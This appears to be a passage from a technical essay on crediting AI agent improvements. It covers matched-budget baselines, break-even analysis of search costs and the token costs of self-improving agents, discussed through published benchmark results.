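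reduction = 1 − (new agent's total cost on S) / (old agent's total cost on S)

The average cost over all tasks can fall because the new agent gives up sooner on tasks it fails, or rise because it works longer on hard tasks it now solves. Comparing costs on S removes both effects.

The search produced two agents for each model family. Yang and colleagues directed one line of the search at finding missing abilities and the other at improving how the agent changes its plans. The table uses the paper's names for them, "capability" and "adaptive". The split between tasks that only one agent solved follows from the published totals.

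| Agent and benchmark | Tasks solved, old and new | Only new / only old | Change in average cost | Change on shared successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, capability, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 39 and 49 of 89 | 16 / 6 | +3% | +2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, adaptive, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 39 and 40 of 89 | 9 / 8 | −6% | −15% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, capability, SWE-bench Verified | 98 and 104 of 120 | 9 / 3 | −21% | −36% |
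| DeepSeek V4 Flash, capability, SWE-bench Multilingual | 41 and 40 of 60 | 3 / 4 | −38% | −53% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, adaptive, SWE-bench Multilingual | 41 and 44 of 60 | 5 / 2 | −36% | −38% |

In the first row, the new agent solved ten more tasks for 3% more money. Retries costing that little are unlikely to have raised accuracy by 11 points, so this looks like a design gain. But the new agent solved 16 tasks that the old one failed and failed 6 that the old one solved, and a split that uneven would occur by chance about 5% of the time. This was also the largest gain among a dozen comparisons, which makes chance a more plausible explanation.

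In the last row, the saving is better supported than the accuracy gain. Yang and colleagues highlight a 5-point rise in accuracy and a 38.5% lower cost on tasks that both versions solved. The saving is measured on 39 tasks, but the rise comes from five tasks gained and two lost. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven nearly half the time.

Comparing costs only on tasks that both agents solved can make an agent look cheaper than it is, because users pay for failures too. An agent that spent ten times as much on every task it failed would look no more expensive. The tasks both agents solve also tend to be easier, so a saving there may not carry over to hard ones. It makes sense to report the cost across all tasks as well.

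Yang and colleagues also compared one of their agents with Codex, the best of nine harnesses in a public test on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Each solved 73 of the 89 tasks, including seven that the other didn't. The difference is zero with a standard error of 4.2 percentage points, so either one could be better by as much as 8 points.

### When bought accuracy deserves credit

Accuracy gained from extra compute can still be valuable. The matched-budget baseline assumes that the incumbent could have reached the same accuracy with the same budget, and often it couldn't.

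A developer with a large compute budget should credit a design that can make use of it, because retrying and voting level off while some designs continue to improve. With GPT-5.4, editing the harness helped in the EdgeBench games only over the longer run, and more retries would not have stopped the old HotpotQA harness from repeating its search.

Retrying also needs a verifier. For a research summary or a long report, neither a unit test nor a vote can pick the best of ten drafts. The incumbent agent may then have no simple way to produce better work with $3 than with $1, and in that case most of the candidate's gain comes from its design. Evaluators still have to run the matched-budget baseline, but it will often be weak.

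Some evaluations measure what a system can do regardless of budget. Someone who wants to know whether an agent could break into a company's network should assume that an attacker may pay for thousands of attempts. The relevant figure is the highest success rate that any known method reaches at the largest plausible budget. The matched-budget baseline is still useful, because if plain retries succeed as often as the new harness, the danger existed before the change.

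*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests AI systems on 68 problems connected with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Bloom selected them from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty. A system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. Epoch AI (2026), the research group that runs the benchmark, gives each model one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

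Five AI systems took the test at $300 per problem, and GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%). By late October 2026, Epoch AI listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, with or without AI and with no common spending limit.

The jump from two to 17 shows that the result under a fixed budget shouldn't be read as the limit of what is possible, but it doesn't measure the effect of a larger budget, since the longer list also includes other systems and may include human mathematicians. A system that needs $3,000 to solve a problem gets the same zero as one that could never solve it. The need for a formal proof may lower the score further, as Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* acknowledges. To isolate the effect of money, testers would have to run the same system on the same problems with several budgets.

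Fixed budgets are still useful for comparing models. If one company spent $300 per problem and another spent $30,000, readers could learn little from the scores about which model was better.

### How the split depends on the budget

The design gain is a different number at each budget. Write it as

D(b) = A(h′, b) − A(h, b)

Suppose that the developers in the invented case also run a shortened version of the candidate at $1, and both agents at $10:

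| Budget per task | Incumbent, voting above $1 | Candidate | Design gain D(b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 60% | 50% | −10 |
| $3 | 70% | 72% | +2 |
| $10 | 72% | 80% | +8 |

The two accuracy-cost curves cross just below $3. The candidate does worse at $1 because the review step leaves too little money for the work, and it does better at $10 because the accuracy from voting has levelled off.

The observed gain from the incumbent at $1 to the candidate at $3 is 12 points, and there are two ways to split it:

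12 = D($3) + [A(h, $3) − A(h, $1)] = 2 + 10

12 = D($1) + [A(h′, $3) − A(h′, $1)] = −10 + 22

Both splits are correct. Under the first, the new design is slightly better and most of the gain comes from compute. Under the second, the new design is much worse, but it makes better use of extra money. Averaging the two would give a design gain of −4, which is not the gain at either budget. If the curves stayed the same distance apart, D(b) would be constant and the two splits would agree.

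Zhang, Xu and Chen found that when the planner could see the bug report, planning did worse than direct work under the lower token limit but better under the higher one.

For a deployment decision, the right budget is what users will pay. If nobody will spend more than $1 per task, the candidate in the table is a step backwards, regardless of how it performs at $10. If the budget isn't known, developers can report D(b) at two or three budgets, but they should fix these in advance. Otherwise a person or a search program can pick the budget that makes the candidate look best.

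Matching budgets is harder when a candidate is cheaper than the incumbent, because it means cutting the incumbent's compute instead of giving it more attempts. HarnessPro's lite harness cost $0.43 per task on Terminal-Bench 2, about half as much as the unchanged Codex harness. The closest available baseline is the RHO harness with low reasoning effort, which cost $0.45 and solved 62.7% of the tasks. The lite harness solved 72.9%, or about six more of the 59 tasks. On SWE-bench Pro, the lite harness led the low-effort RHO harness by 13 points and cost $0.80, compared with $1.08.

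## Counting the cost of finding the improvement

The crediting rules so far compare the inference compute that agents use on each task and leave out the compute used to find the new agent. HarnessPro's lite harness needed little compute to run, but the search that found it had already run many harnesses on training and validation tasks.

The search cost, C0, is a one-time expense. It covers the calls that write candidates and the runs that test them, including those for unsuccessful candidates. The running cost, C_d, recurs with each task, so a designed agent costs C0 + n · C_d in total over n tasks. The search cost per task falls as n grows, and a search that seems wasteful after a hundred tasks may add very little to the cost of each task after a million.

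### The break-even number of tasks

Suppose that the designed agent has accuracy a_d, and that the initial agent has accuracy a_i and running cost C_i. After n tasks, the designed agent has given n · a_d correct answers on average, and each has cost (C0 + n · C_d) / (n · a_d). The initial agent needed no search, so its correct answers cost C_i / a_i each, however many tasks it runs. The two are equal when

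C0 + n · C_d = n · a_d · C_i / a_i

which gives

n = C0 / (a_d · C_i / a_i − C_d)

The first term in the denominator is what it would cost to get the designed agent's correct answers from the initial agent instead, so the whole denominator is the saving per task. It is positive only if C_d / a_d is less than C_i / a_i, so the designed agent must be cheaper per correct answer even before the cost of the search is included. Otherwise, the designed agent never breaks even, no matter how many tasks it runs.

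In a hypothetical example, the initial agent solves 60% of tasks at $0.10 per task, and searching for a better agent costs $300. The table shows when the search pays for itself, depending on the agent it finds.

| Designed agent | Saving per task | Break-even |
|---|---|---|
| 72% at $0.10 | 2 cents | 15,000 tasks |
| 72% at $0.11 | 1 cent | 30,000 tasks |
| 72% at $0.12 | none | never |
| 69% at $0.11 | 0.5 cents | 60,000 tasks |
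| 66% at $0.11 | none | never |

Small errors in the inputs can change the break-even number a lot. If an agent that costs $0.11 scores 72% by luck when its true accuracy is 69%, the true break-even number is twice the apparent one. If its true accuracy is 66%, the search never pays for itself. When a harness gains no accuracy on held-out tasks, as in Wang and colleagues' test on Terminal-Bench, the cost of the search can be recovered only if the harness is cheaper to run.

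The break-even formula above also values a correct answer at only C_i / a_i, the initial agent's cost per correct answer. Many answers are worth more than that to the user. If a correct answer is worth V dollars, the designed agent's net benefit per task is (a_d − a_i) · V − (C_d − C_i), and the number of tasks needed to recover the search cost is C0 divided by that amount. Setting V = C_i / a_i gives the formula above. If V is $1, the 72% agent at $0.12 per task, which never breaks even in the table, recovers its search cost after 3,000 tasks.

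### Searches that rarely paid for themselves

El and colleagues ran this calculation on ADAS-style searches, in which a meta-agent writes new agents as code. They used four question sets: MGSM (maths problems), MMLU (exam questions), DROP (reading comprehension) and GPQA (graduate-level science). In each search, GPT-4o wrote 30 agents, which ran on GPT-3.5. The initial agents were seven hand-made designs, including majority voting and debate, so the comparison already included some simple ways of using extra compute.

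The designed agents cost more to run on average. They broke even at about 15,000 questions on DROP and MMLU, but never on MGSM or GPQA.

Even the two successes depended on which earlier designs the meta-agent's prompt contained. El and colleagues tried three versions of the prompt. The first, which ADAS uses, contained all the earlier designs. The second contained only the seven initial ones, so no new agent built on another. The third contained the seven best designs so far. The table shows percentage scores on held-out questions, averaged over three searches.

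| Questions | Best initial agent | All earlier designs | Initial designs only | Seven best designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 64.8 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| MGSM | 38.4 | 41.2 | 51.8 | 53.5 |
| MMLU | 62.8 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 65.8 |
| GPQA | 30.0 | 29.7 | 31.3 | 28.5 |
| Mean | 49.0 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 55.2 |

Ignoring earlier designs gave scores 3.7 points higher on average than accumulating them. Most of that gap comes from MGSM, where scores varied by several points between searches, so its size is uncertain. Accumulating designs also made the prompt longer with every round, so each new design was more expensive to write, and the resulting agents were the most expensive to run. Only the version that ignored earlier designs ever broke even.

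El and colleagues conclude that showing the meta-agent the best designs works better than ignoring them. This holds for the questions used in the search, but on held-out questions the average was 0.7 points lower when the meta-agent saw the best designs. Earlier attempts can still help a search, as they did in the text classification experiment with Meta-Harness, which used a much newer coding agent.

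On MGSM, the search without earlier designs in the prompt raised accuracy from 38.4% to 51.8%, by far its largest gain, but never paid for itself because the designed agent cost too much to run. Going by these averages and the break-even formula, that agent must have cost at least 35% more per question than the initial one. On MMLU, where the search did pay for itself, the designed agent can't have cost more than about 8% extra.

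El and colleagues found that the designs mostly succeeded on the same questions. The 29 designs paid for but not selected in each search might have been worth keeping if they had been good at different questions and there had been some way to send each question to the right agent.

### A search that looks for savings

None of those searches tried to make agents cheaper. Kapoor and colleagues tried this in their HotPotQA experiment, with a search that aimed for both high accuracy and short prompts. They started from DSPy, a framework that improves a language-model program by choosing worked examples to put in its prompts. By default, it puts as many as eight examples in each prompt, and the user pays for those tokens on every call.

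The modified search tried 16 combinations of temperature, formatting instructions, and the number and choice of examples. It used 100 questions, with another 200 reserved for testing. An agent got credit for a question if it retrieved all the Wikipedia articles needed to answer it. Costs are at May 2024 prices.

| Model and agent | Accuracy | Running cost per 100 tasks | Search cost |
|---|---|---|---|
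| GPT-3.5, no optimization | 43.6% | $0.095 | none |
| GPT-3.5, DSPy examples | 47.0% | $0.384 | $0.03 |
| GPT-3.5, DSPy random search | 49.5% | $0.376 | $2.70 |
| GPT-3.5, joint optimization | 50.9% | $0.174 | $2.71 |
| Llama-3-70B, no optimization | 44.8% | $0.194 | none |
| Llama-3-70B, DSPy examples | 62.2% | $0.661 | $0.03 |
| Llama-3-70B, DSPy random search | 61.7% | $0.643 | $4.82 |
| Llama-3-70B, joint optimization | 60.1% | $0.374 | $3.84 |

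Kapoor and colleagues report that joint optimization cut the running cost by 53% with GPT-3.5 and by 41% with Llama, at similar accuracy, and that the savings covered the cost of the search after 1,350 tasks. Based on the costs in the table, the break-even point against the agent with plain DSPy examples is about 1,280 tasks for GPT-3.5 and 1,330 for Llama. DSPy's random search cost about as much as joint optimization, so compared with the agent that search produced, the savings start almost immediately.

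These figures treat the accuracies as equal. Under the formula for cost per correct answer, joint optimization breaks even with plain DSPy examples after about 1,110 tasks for GPT-3.5, where it was more accurate, and about 1,440 for Llama, where it was less accurate.

The choice of initial agent matters far more than this adjustment. Joint optimization never breaks even against the unoptimized agent on either model. With GPT-3.5, a correct result costs 0.22 cents from the unoptimized agent and 0.34 cents from the jointly optimized one, even if the search is counted as free. The search pays for itself after 1,350 tasks because that comparison starts from an expensive default agent. A user who wants the extra accuracy can still justify the search, because each additional success with GPT-3.5 costs only about one cent to run.

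The experiment is small and the models are old, but it shows why this search recovered its cost so much sooner than those of El and colleagues. The search cost less than $4 and selected for a low running cost.

### Agents that keep learning while they work

In the cases discussed so far, the search for improvements ends before the agent starts work. *The RSI Tax* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) studies agents that keep updating themselves between tasks. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, which strictly means that a system improves the process by which it improves. The paper uses the term more loosely, for an agent that updates its notes, skills or harness from experience while the underlying model stays the same.

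Their experiment gives each agent a stream of tasks in a fixed order. The agent attempts a task, the software records the result, and only then may the agent learn from it. An agent may rerun an old task to test an idea, but the original result stands. This scoring avoids crediting an agent for tasks it has already practised on. The total cost is

N_total = N_task + N_RSI

where N_task is the tokens spent on the tasks themselves and N_RSI, the "RSI tax", is everything spent on trying to improve, including updates the agent rejects.

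One stream had 105 software tasks in seven chains of 15, and the agents lost what they had learned at the end of each chain. The other was the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, with no resets. Zhang and colleagues compared six methods on two models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Luna:

- Static never changes.
- ReasoningBank extracts strategies from each finished task and retrieves them for later ones.
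- EvoSkill searches for reusable skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts.
- Meta-Harness rewrites the agent's control code.
- RRSI also edits the harness, with restraints meant to discourage changes that only suit the benchmark.
- Simple Reflection with Notes (SRN) keeps one short note.

SRN is the low-compute baseline and about as simple as a learning agent can be. After every four tasks, the model reads the current note and excerpts from the tasks it failed, then writes a new note of at most 2,048 tokens. The new note replaces the old one untested, and the agent sees it in all later tasks.

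The table gives the share of tasks solved and the total tokens in millions.

| Method | Software, DeepSeek | Software, Luna | Terminal, DeepSeek | Terminal, Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 43.8%; 488 | 38.1%; 180 | 69.7%; 186 | 66.3%; 79 |
| ReasoningBank | 40.0%; 521 | 37.1%; 191 | 69.7%; 199 | 67.4%; 85 |
| Meta-Harness | 45.7%; 977 | 40.0%; 496 | 77.5%; 763 | 65.2%; 318 |
| EvoSkill | 41.0%; 1,167 | 40.0%; 612 | 71.9%; 899 | 68.5%; 359 |
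| RRSI | 44.8%; 1,093 | 39.0%; 574 | 74.2%; 606 | 61.8%; 454 |
| SRN | 48.6%; 493 | 41.0%; 157 | 78.7%; 215 | 68.5%; 87 |

SRN matched or beat Meta-Harness, EvoSkill and RRSI in every column. It used 65.6% fewer tokens than Meta-Harness on average, 68.2% fewer than RRSI and 71.0% fewer than EvoSkill. It scored 4.7 points higher than the static agent and used 3.6% more tokens.

The token differences are too large to be noise, but the accuracy differences are much less certain. Over all four columns, SRN solved 225 of 388 tasks, Meta-Harness 217 and the static agent 207. If two agents disagree on a fifth of the tasks, the standard error of the difference is about nine tasks. SRN's lead over the static agent is then about two standard errors, and its lead over Meta-Harness is less than one. Each method was also run only once, with one order of tasks. The results suggest that the methods that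 used more tokens showed no advantage, but they don't establish that a note is better than a new harness.

Zhang and colleagues didn't let the static agent use the extra tokens for retries or voting. On the DeepSeek terminal stream, Meta-Harness used enough tokens in total for the static agent to have attempted each task about four times.

### Most of the money goes on checking

Zhang and colleagues split the tax into three activities. Verification runs the current agent or a candidate on finished tasks to decide which agent to keep. Exploration makes extra attempts and analyzes records to find ideas. Writing produces the new note, skill or code. They also traced how much of the tax went on things that no later task used. The table shows totals across all four settings, in millions of tokens.

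| Method | Verification | Exploration | Writing | Total tax | Share on things never used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank | 0 | 25 | 24 | 49 | 64% |
| Meta-Harness | 1,234 | 297 | 92 | 1,649 | 53% |
| EvoSkill | 1,643 | 455 | 5 | 2,103 | 38% |
| RRSI | 1,657 | 45 | 68 | 1,771 | 24% |
| SRN | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0% |

(Meta-Harness's total includes 26 million tokens that fit none of the three activities.)

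Verification, the step that decides whether to credit a change, accounted for 75% of the tax for Meta-Harness, 78% for EvoSkill and 94% for RRSI. The periodic updates checked candidates on only the last four tasks, or the last two in one setting. For an agent that solves 70% of tasks, a score on four tasks has a standard error of about 23 points, so these checks could hardly distinguish a good change from a bad one. SRN skipped the checks with no visible loss, but an agent that adopts every change untested has no protection against harmful ones.

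Some of the tokens used in the search could not have led to an improvement. At one point, the current Meta-Harness agent had a perfect score on its four tasks, so no candidate could do strictly better, as the rule required. The software still used 604,000 tokens testing one. In another round, EvoSkill used 58 million tokens rechecking old versions and making new attempts, and ended without proposing a change.

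Part of this waste comes from how Zhang and colleagues adapted the methods. The original EvoSkill uses a fixed validation set, so it doesn't have to recheck its old versions each time the recent tasks change. On the DeepSeek terminal stream, rechecking alone took 497 million tokens, compared with 182 million for the 89 tasks themselves. The original Meta-Harness doesn't have the strict acceptance rule. Both methods were also built to search before deployment, but the experiment gave them 22 chances to update over 89 tasks. Zhang and colleagues are open about these changes, but the results are better evidence about frequent searching during short streams than about either method in its usual role.

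The last column of the table is a rough guide to waste, because something a later task used may not have helped, and an unused candidate may have helped guide the search. The token counts also include cached input in full, and input made up about 98% of the tax for Meta-Harness and EvoSkill, so the gap in dollars could be smaller.

### How the search cost reverses a comparison

On the DeepSeek terminal stream, Meta-Harness used 184 million tokens on the tasks themselves, 14% fewer than SRN's 214 million, and solved nearly as many tasks (69, against 70 for SRN). But with the search included, Meta-Harness used 763 million tokens, about 3.6 times SRN's 215 million.

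The saving in tokens per task may be real, and over a longer stream it could in principle offset the tokens used by the search. Meta-Harness saved about 0.34 million tokens per task and used 578 million on updates. If the developers had stopped the search and kept the same saving, they would have needed about 1,700 tasks to match SRN's total token use. This estimate is rough because the task tokens come from all the versions used during the search, and the final version could save more or less.

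If the search carries on at the same rate, however, a longer stream doesn't help. Suppose that each update costs U tokens and comes after every k tasks. The cost per task is then

C_d + U / k

and the second term never shrinks, however many tasks arrive. Meta-Harness spent about 26 million tokens per update here, or 6.5 million per task, to save 0.34 million. Each update would have to serve about 77 tasks instead of four to cover its cost.

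The extra accuracy also took a lot of tokens. Meta-Harness solved seven more tasks than the static agent and used 577 million more tokens, or 82 million per additional success. SRN solved eight more tasks than the static agent, using 3.6 million tokens per additional success. A single attempt by the static agent used about 2.1 million tokens.

### An advantage that survives at equal tokens

Other self-improvement methods do better when the cost of the search is counted. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines the agent that solves tasks and the agent that edits it into one program, so the editor can also rewrite itself. The software keeps an archive of versions, and in each generation it picks a promising one, lets it modify itself, tests the result and adds it to the archive. In principle, money spent on a better editor makes every later improvement cheaper. The paper reports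 that an editor developed on paper review and robotics remained useful for grading maths, but states that the results don't yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

*Predict Before You Modify* (Xie, Xu and Jiang, 2026) adds a forecasting step to this method. Before the software tests a modified agent, a language model predicts how the agent will do on each task. If the predicted score is below the parent version's, the editor gets one chance to revise its change. The forecaster's instructions also change as its predictions prove right or wrong.

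Xie and colleagues measured each search by the average of its best score so far, taken over the whole budget:

AUBC = (1/B) · ∫ F(c) dc, from c = 0 to B

Here F(c) is the best score reached within a compute budget of c, so a search that finds a good agent early gets a higher value. The budget includes all tokens used for editing, forecasting and testing, but not the compute later used to run the winning agent.

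On Polyglot, a set of coding exercises in several languages, the median score over five runs of 40 generations was 0.306 with forecasts and 0.210 for HyperAgents without them, a lead of 46%. But a full run took 170 million tokens on average with forecasts, compared with 49 million without. When Xie and colleagues gave both methods 44 million tokens, the lead shrank to 10.9%. Most of the original lead therefore came from using more tokens per generation.

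Some of the extra tokens went on testing agents rather than on forecasting. An agent first attempted ten tasks and went on to the other 50 only if it solved at least four. In the median run, 45% of generations passed this screen with forecasts and 5% without, so better candidates used more tokens in testing. The screen also exaggerates differences in score, because skipped tasks count as failures. An agent that solves three of the ten gets 5%, while one that solves four and keeps up that rate gets 40%.

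A stricter baseline, which revised every change once without a forecast, came closer to the forecasting method. When each used 146 million tokens, the forecasting method was ahead by 3.9%, but the confidence interval for the difference includes zero. Revising a change before testing it is therefore likely worth the tokens, but it is unclear whether the forecasts add anything.

On 166 held-out coding tasks, the agents found with forecasts improved on the initial agent by 13.25 points, and those found without forecasts improved on it by 5.42. But these agents came from full runs, so the search with forecasts used more than three times as many tokens. Search compute also helps explain the results on maths grading, where a forecaster from the earlier paper-review and robotics runs raised held-out accuracy by 4 points over a fresh one. The token count for the maths grading runs excludes initialization,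 so it presumably also excludes the roughly 141 million tokens used in the run that produced the forecaster.

### Spreading the cost over many uses

In *Skill∞*, Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026) reused the result of one search many times. Their system writes skills for agents by following a "meta-skill", a set of instructions for improving skills. It first refines the meta-skill by applying it to itself on a few practice problems, then uses the refined version to write skills for 83 tasks from SkillsBench, a benchmark that covers office work, science, software and other fields.

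Refining the meta-skill took 98 million input tokens, about as many as optimizing eleven task skills. Each task skill took another 8.7 million. The share of the refinement that each skill has to carry depends on how many skills use it:

| Skills written with the refined meta-skill | Refinement tokens per skill | Addition to each skill's cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 million | about 1,100% |
| 11 | 8.9 million | about 100% |
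| 83 | 1.2 million | 13% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 million | 1% |

GPT-6 Luna passed 60.7% of the trials with skills from the refined meta-skill, 55.9% with skills from the original one, 56.4% with human-written skills, and 45.5% with no skills. SkillEvolver, a rival method with a fixed procedure, reached 54.5% using 8.1 million tokens per skill.

A matched-budget baseline would give the original meta-skill 13% more tokens per skill. Tao and colleagues didn't run one, but it seems unlikely that the extra tokens would gain the full 4.8 points. On a subset of tasks chosen because optimization helped there, going from one candidate per skill to eight raised the pass rate from 47.5% to 82.5%, or about 12 points per doubling. At that rate, 13% more tokens would add about two points, and less on ordinary tasks. Noise is a bigger worry, since 4.8 points is only four tasks out of 83, and the refined version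 did worse in three of the eight fields.

The tokens used to create a task skill also have to be spread over repeated uses. Each skill serves a single benchmark task, and 8.7 million tokens is a lot for a task that comes up once. The same model used about 0.9 million tokens per task as the static agent on Terminal-Bench. If SkillsBench tasks are of similar size, creating one skill takes about as many tokens as ten attempts. A company that files the same kind of report every day would soon get enough use from the skill to justify this. For a one-off job, ten attempts are probably a better use of the tokens, provided that there is a way to pick out the successful one. The published counts leave out the tokens used in the test trials, so they don't show whether an agent uses fewer tokens per run with a skill than without one.

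### Adding the search to the matched budget

A crediting process can take reuse into account by adding each task's share of the search to the candidate's budget:

b′ = C_d + C0 / n

The incumbent then gets b′ per task to spend on retries or votes. In the invented example, the designed agent solves 72% of tasks at $0.11 each after a $300 search. If the developers expect 1,000 tasks, b′ is $0.41, and the incumbent can make four attempts at each one. With a good verifier, the incumbent would probably win, and the design would get no credit. If they expect 100,000 tasks, b′ is $0.113, which pays for only one attempt. The incumbent then stays at 60%, and the design is credited with a 12-point design gain.

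The developers should choose n before the search and avoid overestimating it. A new model may make the harness unnecessary well before it has run 30,000 tasks, which would take five months at 200 tasks a day. C0 should also include the cost of failed searches. If only one search in three produces an agent worth keeping, each success costs $900, and the break-even point rises from 30,000 tasks to 90,000.
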